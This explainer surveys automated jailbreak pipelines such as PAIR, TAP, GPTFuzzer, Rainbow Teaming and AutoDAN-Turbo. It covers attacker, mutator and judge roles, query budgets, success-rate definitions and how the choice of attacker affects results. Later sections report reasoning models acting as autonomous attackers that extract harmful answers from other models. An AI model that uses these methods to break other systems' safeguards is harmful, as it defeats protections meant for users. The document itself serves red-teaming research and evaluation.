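# Which models automated jailbreak pipelines use as attacker, mutator and judge

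## What jobs do language models do in an automated jailbreak pipeline?

Companies train their language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. People wrote the earliest jailbreaks by hand, but researchers wanted to produce them faster, both to test models before release and to provide examples for further safety training. One early automated method, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), searches for odd strings of characters that make a model comply. It needs access to the model's internals and, with its usual settings, about 256,000 queries for each harmful request. The *automated jailbreak pipelines* surveyed here use ordinary language instead. One language model writes the prompts, the model under test answers them, and another model decides whether the answers break the rules.

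### The roles

The model under test is the *target*. An *attacker* is a model that receives a harmful request and a record of failed attempts, and writes and revises prompts meant to make the target comply. Some pipelines start from existing prompts or templates and use a *mutator*, a model that rewrites one of these into a new candidate. The two jobs differ mainly in what the model receives.

Judging also involves two separate jobs. The *in-loop judge* assesses attempts during the search, and the pipeline uses its verdicts to choose what to try next and when to stop. The *final judge* gives the verdicts used to calculate the published number, and it may be a language model, a small classifier or a person. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests, or of prompts, that the final judge counts as successes. Papers often use "judge" for either job, and some use other names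 for the in-loop judge, such as "evaluator" or "scorer".

They also define success differently. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) sorts responses into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and counts both kinds of compliance as jailbreaks, even when the forbidden content comes with a warning. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) has a model score each response from 1 to 10 and counts only a 10 as a jailbreak. An answer that supplies the content but hedges it could easily count as a jailbreak in *GPTFUZZER* but not in *Tree of Attacks*.

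### Open-weight and hosted models

Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* and run their own copy. A *hosted model* is available only through its provider's service, and the provider can change or withdraw it. Providers often offer dated *snapshots*, such as GPT-4-0613, and behaviour can differ between snapshots. For example, Yu and colleagues show a jailbreak template that worked on an older snapshot of GPT-3.5 but failed on its successor.

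These terms don't specify whose machine the model runs on, so "open-weight" in a methods section does not mean that the researchers ran the model themselves. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) used public services for all its experiments, including those with open-weight models. A later team could still download the same open weights, which it could not do for a model offered only as a hosted service.

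A newcomer to this literature will keep meeting the same few models:

- Vicuna is an open-weight chat model that academic researchers made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama. The 13-billion-parameter version is the common one in these papers.
- Mixtral is an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, larger than Vicuna.
- Llama 2 is Meta's open-weight family of 2023, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its chat versions had heavy safety training and make stubborn targets.
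- Gemma is Google's family of fairly small open-weight models.
- GPT-3.5 is the hosted OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT, and some papers simply call it "ChatGPT".
- GPT-4 is OpenAI's stronger hosted successor, which turns up as a target and very often as a judge.
- Llama Guard is an open-weight safety classifier from Meta, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B that labels a prompt and its response safe or unsafe.

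All of these models are old by 2026 standards. Recent pipelines use newer models in the same roles, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

### Four shapes of loop

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the method of Chao and colleagues, is the simplest. The attacker receives a harmful request and writes a candidate prompt, with a short note on how it improves on earlier ones. The target answers the prompt, and the in-loop judge scores the answer. If the attempt failed, PAIR adds the prompt, answer and score to the attacker's conversation history for the next try. The target receives only the current prompt. PAIR runs many short conversations, or streams, in parallel because long conversations bring diminishing returns and very long ones lead the attacker to repeat itself.

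In each round of TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the attacker writes several variations on every current prompt. The in-loop judge discards variations that have drifted from the original request before they reach the target, then scores the target's answers to the rest. The pipeline carries only the best-scoring prompts into the next round. Mehrotra and colleagues describe PAIR as the special case with one variation per round and no pruning. They also tested TAP with individual parts removed, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 target queries. Without branching, the success rate fell to 48%. Without the off-topic check, it was 72%, and the average rose to 55.4 queries. This suggests that branching accounts for most of the gain in success and that the off-topic check mainly reduces the number of queries.

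Mutation pipelines keep a pool of prompts and make new ones from it. GPTFuzzer borrows its design from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many variations on an input. It starts with 77 human-written templates, each with a slot for a harmful question. In each round, the pipeline picks a template, the mutator rewrites it (for example, by shortening it or combining it with another), and the target answers the new template with a question filled in. If the judge finds a jailbreak, the new template joins the pool. Unlike a PAIR prompt, which is written for one question, a good template can be reused for many.

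In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) wanted prompts that were varied as well as successful, so they stored them in a grid, or archive. One axis lists ten categories of risk, the other lists ten styles of attack, and each cell holds one prompt. The pipeline draws a stored prompt, chooses a different cell, and has the mutator rewrite the prompt to fit that cell. The in-loop judge compares the target's answer to the new prompt with its answer to the cell's current prompt, and the cell keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer. The team preferred comparisons to scores partly because once a prompt has the maximum score on a fixed scale, a better prompt cannot score higher.

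*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a memory of attack methods. Its attacker, target and in-loop judge work much as they do in PAIR, but two more models process the logs. A *summariser* compares two logged attempts with different scores and writes a short description of what made the difference, which the pipeline stores in a library as a "strategy". A *text-embedding model*, which turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers, indexes each strategy by the target's response before the improvement. When the target later gives a similar response, the pipeline retrieves the strategy and passes it to the attacker.

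The library is fixed during the final test, and the summariser is not used. By then, the pipeline has already made five learning passes over the same 400 requests it is tested on. Familiarity with these requests probably explains little of the result, because the team gave the competing methods the same total number of iterations and reports a loss of less than 4% when it used the library on requests from other datasets.

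### Counting the calls

By default, PAIR runs 30 streams of at most 3 rounds each, which allows 90 target queries for one harmful request. Each query needs an attacker call before it and a judge call after it, so an attack that never succeeds takes 270 model calls, 180 of them to the attacker and judge. Successful runs stop early, and with Mixtral attacking Vicuna they took 10 queries on average.

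With its published settings, TAP keeps up to 10 prompts per round (the width), writes 4 variations on each (the branching factor) and runs to a depth of 10. Mehrotra and colleagues give the product, 400, as the cap on target queries. Their more exact formula gives 380, because the tree grows from a single root and has only 4 candidates in its first round and 16 in its second. Each candidate also requires an attacker call and an off-topic check, and each answer requires a scoring call, so a search in which nothing was pruned and nothing succeeded would make roughly 1,500 calls in total.

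Actual searches used far fewer queries than that. TAP averaged 28.8 target queries per request against GPT-4 and fewer than 30 against most other targets, but it averaged 66.4 against Llama 2 7B and 116.2 against Anthropic's hosted Claude 3 Opus. These averages include failed requests, while PAIR's figure of 10 covers only successes, so the two papers' query counts are not directly comparable.

### What a success rate counts

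These repeated tries raise the attack success rate, since a pipeline with 90 chances at a request needs only one to work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because most such rates give the share of *goals* met, not the share of attacks that worked. They compare a rate based on one response per request with a rate that counts a request as broken if any of 392 responses succeeds. If each response from the same target has a 1% chance of succeeding, the first rate would be 1% and the second would be 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

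The denominator varies as well:

| Work | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|
| PAIR and TAP | Harmful requests, each a success if any try works |
| GPTFuzzer | Questions, using the single best template (top-1) or any of the best five (top-5) |
| Rainbow Teaming | Prompts in the finished archive |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Harmful requests, after the library has been built |

A 90% success rate in Rainbow Teaming means that most of its stored prompts work, while in TAP it means that at least one prompt worked for most requests. There is no simple way to convert one figure into the other because Rainbow Teaming's main experiments don't use a fixed list of requests.

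### One model in several roles, and two judges

A model's role depends on its instructions and inputs, so one general-purpose model can fill several roles. TAP's in-loop judge does two jobs, each with its own instructions. Rainbow Teaming uses one Llama 2 model as both mutator and in-loop judge, and AutoDAN-Turbo's attacker is also its summariser. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), the attacker also grades the target's responses. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), Qwen3-8B is the mutator, the judge that filters out refusals, and one of the targets. Sharing a model means there are fewer models to set up and run, but it can also give the roles the same blind spots. This does the most damage when the in-loop judge and the final judge share them.

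The search can select for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly passes one harmless answer in a hundred, at random, and the target refuses every time. Over PAIR's 90 queries, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. The search stops at that answer and returns it. If the same judge is then used to calculate the published success rate, it will most likely repeat its mistake, while a judge with unrelated errors would probably catch it.

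A judge model makes more errors on some kinds of answers than on others. When Chao and colleagues checked Llama Guard against human labels, it wrongly classed 7% of harmless answers as jailbreaks. Yet PAIR, with Llama Guard as its judge, recorded no successes on 100 requests to Claude 2.1. A classifier presumably seldom misclassifies a flat refusal as a jailbreak. The risk of error is in evasive or partly compliant answers, which an automated search for jailbreaks tends to produce.

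*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds, using 6,642 human labels, that many attacks owe part of their reported success to judges' false positives. It classes PAIR among the attacks that run independently of judge feedback. This seems to conflict with PAIR's algorithm, which returns the judge's score to the attacker and ends the search when the judge rules an attack successful.

Adding a second judge afterwards helps only with the answers that judge sees. *REPRO* (2026), a pipeline that reports success rates of 100%, re-scored its successful attacks under the rubrics of two public benchmarks. The paper concedes that the in-loop judge had already picked those attacks. It describes the missing check as having a judge outside the loop score a stratified sample that humans also label.

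The separation changes the success count more in some cases than in others. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran PAIR and TAP, among other attacks, on recent Anthropic models and passed every apparent success to a panel of five judge models from different vendors. The panel upheld 15.5% of the successes that the in-loop judge had flagged for PAIR against Claude Opus 4.8, and 93.8% of those for TAP against Claude Fable 5.1. The 93.8% comes from the only round of TAP in which the attacker also served as in-loop judge. The target and the attacker had both changed by then, so the figure doesn't support using the attacker as judge, but it does show that sharing a model does not always inflate the count.

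Chouldechova and colleagues found only a modest drop in success rate when a separate scorer, instead of the final judge, picked the best response. But in the method they re-ran, the scorer and the judge were trained with the same recipe. If they make the same mistakes, using a separate scorer does little to guard against those mistakes.

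## Which models have written the attack prompts?

Open-weight chat models write the prompts in most of the best-known pipelines. Of the five above, only GPTFuzzer relies mainly on a hosted model, ChatGPT. The table lists these five because later work builds on them or competes with them. Liu and colleagues, for instance, compared AutoDAN-Turbo with five other methods, including PAIR, TAP and Rainbow Teaming. The table therefore favours influential methods from 2023 and 2024 and is not a representative sample of the field. "Undisclosed" means the researchers' main description of their set-up doesn't identify the model or version.

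| Method | Role | Model and version | Access | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, original default (2023) | Attacker | Vicuna-13B (v1.5, according to Mehrotra and colleagues) | Open-weight | Smaller than Mixtral, so an option where computing power is limited |
| PAIR, revised version (2024) | Attacker | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Open-weight | Best open model at the time |
| TAP (2023) | Attacker | Vicuna-13B-v1.5 | Open-weight | PAIR's default; the attacker should cope with complex conversations and not refuse |
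| GPTFuzzer (2023) | Mutator | ChatGPT, snapshot undisclosed | Hosted | Balance of performance and cost |
| Rainbow Teaming (2024) | Mutator | Instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B, exact checkpoint undisclosed | Open-weight family | None |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (2024) | Attacker and summariser | Gemma-1.1-7B-it or Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Open-weight | None |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (2024) | Text-embedding model | Undisclosed | Unclear | None |

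PAIR has two rows because its attacker changed, and its paper reports results for both attackers. With Vicuna as the attacker, Chao and colleagues report success on 62% of requests to GPT-4 and 10% of requests to Llama 2. With Mixtral, the figures are 48% and 4%. The Vicuna runs used 50 requests from the AdvBench dataset and the Mixtral runs used 100 from JailbreakBench, so these results don't show that Vicuna is the better attacker. PAIR's success rate is therefore ambiguous unless the attacker and the dataset are named.

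### From trained attackers to prompted ones

Some earlier methods trained a model specially to attack. Samvelyan and colleagues say that two of these, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) and *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), are limited by the need to fine-tune an attacker. They describe the 2022 method as a brute-force search with a language model, and say that it has a steep trade-off between the variety of its prompts and their success rate.

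PAIR, TAP, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN-Turbo all give ready-made models written instructions instead of training an attacker. A team can therefore switch to a better model soon after its release, with no new training. However, Chao and colleagues propose using jailbreaks as training data for a dedicated red-teaming model, and Mehrotra and colleagues think a custom fine-tuned attacker might improve TAP.

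### Three kinds of open-weight attacker

Vicuna and Mixtral, two chat models with light safety training, have both written attack prompts. Chao and colleagues say that both lack the safety alignment of GPT-3.5, and suggest that this helps them as attackers.

"Lightly trained" is a matter of degree. Liu and colleagues include a comparison on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, in which one baseline gives the model each request with no jailbreak. The success rate was 19.8% for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, between 0.8% and 2.8% for the Llama 2 chat models, 21.3% for one snapshot of GPT-3.5 and 33.0% for a later one. By this measure, Vicuna was no more likely than GPT-3.5 to answer harmful requests. Answering a harmful request is a different task from writing a jailbreak prompt, so these figures don't show which model is the better attacker, but they make it harder to explain an attacker's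 performance by its general tendency to comply.

AutoDAN-Turbo uses ordinary safety-trained chat models as attackers, Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-it and Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and also uses both as targets. Liu and colleagues also tried Llama 2 chat models and Google's hosted Gemini Pro as attackers. Safety training evidently does not stop a model from writing effective jailbreak prompts.

Samvelyan and colleagues don't specify exactly which model Rainbow Teaming uses as its mutator. They call it "an instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B model", but elsewhere they call the public chat model "Llama 2-chat 70B". Their cybersecurity experiments use both descriptions, the first for the mutator and the second for part of the judge. The mutator may be the public chat model or another fine-tune of Llama 2, perhaps one with less safety training.

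**"Uncensored" fine-tunes** are open-weight models that developers have trained further so that they seldom refuse. None of the five papers names one as an attacker, though they seem an obvious choice. Mehrotra and colleagues did use WizardVicuna-30B-Uncensored, but only to write a second set of 123 test requests, which were variants of the 50 AdvBench requests. To keep this set from influencing TAP's design, they generated it only after finishing the experiments on the first set, except those on targets released later. The attacker in both sets of experiments was the standard Vicuna, so TAP's results are not evidence about uncensored attackers.

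### What the writer has to read

How much safety training interferes with a model's ability to write attack prompts probably depends on what the pipeline shows the model. The attacker in PAIR and TAP has to read the harmful request, but GPTFuzzer's mutator works only on the template and doesn't need to read the harmful question. This may partly explain why ChatGPT was usable as the mutator, even though it was safety-trained and was also one of GPTFuzzer's targets.

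Yu and colleagues chose a language model as the mutator because conventional fuzzing tools change data at random, which tends to turn sentences into nonsense. Their mutator can shorten, lengthen or rephrase a template, combine templates, or write a new one in a similar style.

Rainbow Teaming's mutator rewrites a prompt to fit its new cell in two steps, first for the risk category and then for the attack style. The pipeline chooses the cell in advance, so the mutator also has to write prompts for categories it would rarely generate on its own.

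AutoDAN-Turbo's summariser records each strategy with a name, a short definition and an example. It receives the list of existing strategies so that it does not record the same idea twice. The library grew to 73 strategies when Gemma was both attacker and summariser, and to 56 when Llama 3 70B was both. The difference could therefore come from the attacks or from how each model summarised them.

The library also depends on a text-embedding model to retrieve strategies. In describing this step, Liu and colleagues cite one paper on OpenAI's hosted embedding models and another on E5, an open-weight family, but don't say which they used. If they used OpenAI's, then a pipeline with an open-weight attacker, summariser and in-loop judge still relied on a hosted service. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so a team reusing the library with a different embedding model would have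 to index every strategy again.

### Where the writing models fell short

Several features of these pipelines make up for weaknesses in the models that write the prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues found that when PAIR used Vicuna as its attacker, most of the prompts drifted from the original request. An off-topic prompt in the conversation history also made the next one more likely to be off-topic. TAP's off-topic check removes such prompts before they enter the history.

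The TAP paper reports that many of PAIR's opening prompts used nearly identical approaches, and suggests that this may be because every stream starts from the same conversation history. Variety therefore grows more slowly than the number of streams. Because TAP branches, fewer of its attacker calls begin with identical histories.

Rainbow Teaming's mutator had a related fault. Some of its new prompts were too close to the old ones, so the pipeline compares each new prompt with its parent and discards it if the wording is too similar. This filter removes about 24% of new prompts. Without it, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the average similarity between prompts in the archive also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical wording. The mutator was reusing successful prompts across the grid.

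GPTFuzzer used ChatGPT as its mutator. Yu and colleagues found that language models often failed to follow instructions to insert new material within a template, so they had ChatGPT write an addition for the beginning instead.

### The model's name is only part of the attacker

The attacker's instructions also affect its success. Chao and colleagues gave Mixtral three different sets of instructions, normally used in parallel streams. When they tested each set separately with Vicuna as the target, Mixtral found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks using just one set.

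They also removed parts of the instructions. Without the worked examples, the success rate fell from 93% to 76%. Without the requirement to assess each attempt before improving on it, the rate fell to 87%. The smaller drop may be little more than chance, since PAIR's main results give 88%, not 93%, for the same attacker and target, but the larger one is harder to dismiss. The effect of the instructions makes Rainbow Teaming harder to reproduce, because Samvelyan and colleagues withheld their mutation instructions to prevent misuse, so another team would have a different mutator even with the right Llama 2 checkpoint.

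Sampling temperature also differs between pipelines. *Temperature* controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its next word, and at zero it always chooses the most likely one. Chao and colleagues set the attacker's temperature to 1 to encourage varied prompts, and Yu and colleagues did the same for their mutator. Rainbow Teaming used 0.7. Liu and colleagues used zero throughout, so variety in AutoDAN-Turbo has to come from changes in the attacker's input, such as newly retrieved strategies. Temperature zero would suit PAIR poorly, because parallel streams with the same instructions would produce the same opening prompt.

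### Newer models in the same roles

The attackers in these pipelines changed quickly as new open-weight models appeared. PAIR moved from Vicuna to Mixtral within a year, and AutoDAN-Turbo was using Llama 3 in 2024. By 2026, ContextualJailbreak was using Qwen3-8B as its mutator, doing work that Vicuna or Mixtral did earlier. One pipeline is not enough evidence that Qwen has become the usual choice, or that hosted models haven't replaced open-weight ones.

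Newer attacker models are not always larger than older ones. Qwen3-8B has fewer parameters than the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna from 2023, and AutoDAN-Turbo offered both a 7-billion-parameter attacker and a 70-billion-parameter one. Newer small models are generally much more capable than older models of the same size, so parameter count is a poor way to compare the strength of attackers from different years.

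## Why were open-weight models chosen to write attacks, and did the choice change the results?

Researchers who explain their choice of attacker mostly say they wanted a model that would not refuse, which may not have required an open-weight model. A few experiments that compare attackers within the same pipeline show that the choice can greatly change the success rate. But hosted attackers do badly in some of these experiments and very well in others.

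### The reasons researchers gave

Mehrotra and colleagues required TAP's attacker to give meaningful replies to a complex history of earlier prompts, answers and scores, and not to refuse to write prompts about harmful subjects. Neither requirement rules out a hosted model. The team used Vicuna, PAIR's default, and left the search for a better attacker to future work. Vicuna's tendency to drift off topic suggests that it met the requirement on refusals better than the one on long histories.

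Chao and colleagues note that PAIR, too, could use any model with a public query service as its attacker. Their main attacker was Mixtral, but they also tried Vicuna and GPT-3.5 for comparison. GPT-3.5 did worst, which they found somewhat surprising. They suggested this was because it had safety training, which Mixtral and Vicuna lacked, and because open-weight attackers are easier to keep to the right output format.

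PAIR requires the attacker model to reply in JSON, a structured text format, so that a program can separate the new prompt from the attacker's note on improvements. With open-weight models, the researchers could write the first few characters of the reply themselves so that the model continued in the right format. They could not do this with GPT-3.5, which also tended to assess a nonexistent previous prompt in the first round.

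This advantage came from the interface, not from having the weights. PAIR's experiments all ran through public services, so the services offering Mixtral and Vicuna must have allowed this control. The advantage was also shrinking. Chao and colleagues mention that OpenAI and other companies had introduced a setting that guarantees valid JSON. That setting would make a reply readable, but it would not stop a model from inventing an assessment.

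PAIR gives reproducibility as a reason to use an open-weight judge, but not as a reason to use an open-weight attacker.

By 2025, refusal had become the standard explanation for choosing open-weight attackers. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* states that earlier studies typically used attackers with minimal safety training, such as Vicuna and Mixtral, because safety-trained models usually refuse to take part. The paper cites other work for this and does not measure how often attackers refuse. It also says that better-protected models can serve as attackers, but only if researchers tailor the instructions to each model.

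### PAIR with three different attackers

Chao and colleagues tested their three attackers on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench. Every test used Vicuna-13B as the target and Llama Guard as the judge, with up to 90 queries to the target per request.

| Attacker | Access | Success rate | Target queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Open-weight | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | Open-weight | 78% | 20.0 |
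| GPT-3.5 | Hosted | 69% | 28.6 |

With only 100 requests, chance can move a success rate by several points. Assuming the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two rates p and q is √(p(1−p)/100 + q(1−q)/100). For Mixtral and Vicuna it is 5.3 points, so their 10-point gap is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 2. The 19-point gap between Mixtral and GPT-3.5 is about 3.4 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The 9-point gap between Vicuna and GPT-3.5 is only about 1.4 standard errors.

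The experiment gives good evidence that Mixtral was a better attacker than GPT-3.5, but only weak evidence that Vicuna was. This matters because Vicuna was PAIR's original attacker and TAP adopted it. Assuming independence is a simplification because all three attackers faced the same requests, so a request-by-request comparison would probably be more sensitive.

The paper's next table gives a rough check on the noise. With the default settings, it reports a 93% success rate and 13.0 queries per success for Mixtral attacking Vicuna, while the attacker comparison reports 88% and 10.0 for the same pairing. The 5-point difference is half of Mixtral's lead over Vicuna as an attacker in that comparison, which shows how imprecise a single run is. With the 93% figure, the lead would be 15 points, or about 3.1 standard errors, so the second result makes it more believable.

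The attackers rank in the same order by query count, but the counts cover only successful requests. If every failed request used all 90 queries, the average over all requests would be about 20 queries for Mixtral, 35 for Vicuna and 48 for GPT-3.5.

None of this shows why GPT-3.5 did worse. Replacing one model with another changes safety training, formatting and general ability all at once. Even counting badly formatted replies would not fully separate these causes, because a refusal is also in the wrong format. General ability alone seems unlikely to explain why GPT-3.5 did worse than Vicuna, since GPT-3.5 was widely considered the stronger model. But skill at writing jailbreak prompts may not closely follow general ability, and the same instructions may suit some models better than others. Vicuna was also both the attacker and the target in its run, which could have helped or hurt its results.

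The success rate is a poor measure of how often the attacker refuses, because PAIR makes so many attempts. Suppose each usable prompt has a 5% chance of success. An attacker that never refuses has 90 chances and succeeds on 99% of requests, while one that refuses half the time has 45 chances and still succeeds on 90%. GPT-3.5 could therefore have refused quite often, though clearly not every time, and still reached 69%.

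### AutoDAN-Turbo's safety-trained attackers

AutoDAN-Turbo is evidence against the idea that an attacker needs light safety training, because all of its attackers were safety-trained. In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues compared Gemma-1.1-7B with Llama 3 70B on 400 requests to each of eight targets. The average success rate was 56.4% with Gemma and 57.7% with Llama 3, which has ten times as many parameters. If the runs are treated as independent, that difference is about one standard error.

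Each model served as both attacker and summariser, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the attacker. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the main table shows Gemma succeeding on 83.8% of requests and Llama 3 on 88.5%, but a later table shows 73.8% for Gemma in what appears to be the same experiment. If the lower figure is right, Gemma's average across targets falls to 55.2%, which is still close to Llama 3's, but Gemma trails by 14.7 percentage points on GPT-4 Turbo.

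In a second experiment with more attackers, Liu and colleagues ran AutoDAN-Turbo with Llama 2 7B and collected a library of 21 strategies. They then tested each of seven attackers against the same seven targets, first with the library fixed and then with new strategies added as the pipeline ran. The table shows each attacker's average over the seven targets, calculated from the published results.

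| Attacker | Access | Average success rate, fixed library | Average success rate, growing library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Open-weight | 37.5% | 37.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | Open-weight | 40.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Open-weight | 41.5% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Open-weight | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | Open-weight | 48.9% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Pro | Hosted | 49.1% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Open-weight | 49.7% | 51.6% |

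Gemini Pro, the only hosted attacker, performs about as well as the best open-weight ones. The clearest difference is between Llama 2 and the other attackers. Llama 2 70B does worse than the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Llama 2's heavy safety training may be responsible, since more refusals would mean fewer usable prompts. But Llama 2 is also the older generation, and the published grid does not count refusals, so lower ability could explain the result equally well.

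Even the weakest Llama 2 attacker averaged 37.5% across the seven targets, compared with 30.4% for Rainbow Teaming, the best competing method in the main experiment. The pipeline seems to have mattered more than the attacker here. The library probably also narrowed the differences between attackers, because it gave them all strategies they would otherwise have had to find.

How much the attacker matters also depends on the target. With the fixed library, success rates across the seven attackers ranged from 30.6% to 34.6% against Llama 2 13B and from 41.4% to 62.8% against Gemma. An experiment with only resistant targets could easily miss a real difference between attackers.

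In the grid, models had no consistent advantage or disadvantage when attacking themselves, as Vicuna did in PAIR's comparison. The most successful attacker against Gemma was Gemma itself, and the same was true of Llama 3 70B, but Llama 2 7B was the least successful attacker against itself.

### What happens when refusal is removed

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends* removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models before using them as attackers, so their refusals did not affect the comparison. The attackers ranged from about half a billion to 72 billion parameters. The paper tested them against 29 targets, including hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in more than 600 pairings.

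Each pairing used the first 50 requests of HarmBench and up to 25 attempts per request. The team ran four attack methods: PAIR, TAP, a persuasion-based method called PAP and a multi-turn method called Crescendo. For each pairing, they took the success rate of the best method. The final verdicts came from a classifier that was not used in the search.

Removing the safety training changed a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, by at most 4 percentage points, so the attackers kept most of their general ability. Removing the training also made many attackers answer the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the target.

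Average success rose almost linearly with the attacker's MMLU-Pro score. The paper gives the rank correlation as above 0.88 in one passage and above 0.84 in another. Success correlated more strongly with the social-science parts of the test than with the science and engineering parts. The paper speculates that good attackers draw on psychological insight and persuasiveness, but acknowledges that a correlation with multiple-choice scores cannot establish this.

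For a given target, what matters is the gap between the two models' scores. The paper measures it in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1−p)):

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

It then fits a straight line to the log-odds of success. The median line across targets, which leaves out four unusually robust Llama models, is:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

This curve predicts low success rates for the older attackers when the target is much more capable than they are. Without their safety training, Vicuna-13B scores 0.25, Mixtral scores 0.40, and Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest attacker in the study, scores 0.62. For a typical target that also scores 0.62, the curve predicts success rates of about 3% with Vicuna, 9% with Mixtral and 31% with Qwen. These are medians, and safety training moves individual targets well away from them. Still, when Vicuna is the attacker, a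 low success rate may be due more to its limited capability than to the target's resistance to attack.

The four exceptions are the three Llama 2 chat models and Llama 3 8B. They resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, which fits the narrow range of results against Llama 2 in AutoDAN-Turbo's grid.

AutoDAN-Turbo's other results fit the median curve less well. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.40 on MMLU-Pro and Llama 3.1 70B scores 0.58, so if the smaller model succeeded on 48% of requests, the predicted rate for the larger one is about 77%. AutoDAN-Turbo used the slightly earlier Llama 3 versions, which averaged 48.3% (8B) and 49.7% (70B) with a fixed library.

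Several differences between the two studies could explain this. AutoDAN-Turbo's attackers kept their safety training, and the larger one may have refused more often. They also had a library of strategies and up to 150 attempts at each request, which may be enough for a weaker model to get most of the successes a stronger one would. The effect of an attacker's ability therefore probably varies between pipelines, and the curve is a better guide to PAIR and TAP, which the study ran, than to methods with a memory.

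The study used no hosted models as attackers, but all the hosted reasoning models it used as targets scored higher than every attacker. If higher-scoring models continue to make better attackers beyond the tested range, a hosted model that didn't refuse would have been the best attacker available.

Crescendo offers some support for this. Its developers used GPT-4 as the attacker. In the new experiments with open-weight attackers, it did worse overall than PAIR and TAP on the same query budget. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* attributes Crescendo's original success to the strength of GPT-4. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by rerunning Crescendo with GPT-4.

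### Reasoning models as attackers

The more recent paper *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested both open-weight and hosted models as attackers. All four attackers were *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B were open-weight, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 3 Mini were hosted. All four received the same instructions. For each of 70 harmful requests, each attacker held a conversation of up to ten turns with each of nine targets. Unlike PAIR's targets, these targets had access to the whole conversation.

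Three judge models scored each answer from 0 to 5, and only the maximum counted as a success.

| Attacker | Access | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 90% | 81–95% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Hosted | 87% | 77–93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hosted | 71% | 60–81% |
| Qwen3 235B | Open-weight | 13% | 7–23% |

The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 came first and last, so whether a model's weights are open explains little of the difference in results here. The gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini could easily be due to chance, but Qwen3 clearly failed.

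The rates are high partly because of how the study counts success. The figures and their confidence intervals match a denominator of 70 requests, so an attacker apparently succeeded on a request if at least one of the nine targets gave a maximum-scoring answer. The headline figure of 97.14% pools all 36 attacker-target pairings and means that only two requests never produced such an answer, so it is not the success rate of a typical pairing. Results for individual targets, pooled over the four attackers, ranged from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.

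Qwen3 failed because it often revealed its plan to the target, despite instructions not to, and because it confused its role and began trying to prevent the jailbreak. Neither fault was a straightforward refusal. The role confusion could come from safety training or from poor instruction-following, and the success rate alone can't be used to tell which. It may not be typical of the Qwen3 family, since the much smaller Qwen3-8B serves as the mutator in ContextualJailbreak.

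DeepSeek-R1's refusals often came too late to affect the result. It sometimes withdrew after a successful jailbreak, citing ethical or safety concerns. Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to stop after one success, usually by thanking the target and asking nothing more, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for further detail. These outcomes all count the same in a success rate, but a team collecting detailed harmful answers for safety training would find Grok 3 Mini more useful.

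Hagendorff and colleagues describe R1's refusals without giving a rate, but they do publish refusal counts for the targets. Each attacker's conversations allowed 6,300 turns, in which targets refused 2,003 times with Qwen3 as the attacker, 1,236 times with DeepSeek-R1, 1,014 with Grok 3 Mini and 801 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini provoked the fewest refusals but came third in success, so avoiding refusals is evidently not enough if the attacker doesn't push for a complete answer.

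The study also gives little evidence on whether reasoning itself makes a better attacker. When the team sent the requests without an attacker, the highest share of maximum scores for any target was about 4%, which shows that the conversations mattered. But the team did not test a non-reasoning attacker in the same set-up, so the benefit could have come from general ability or from the multi-turn format.

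### Were open weights necessary?

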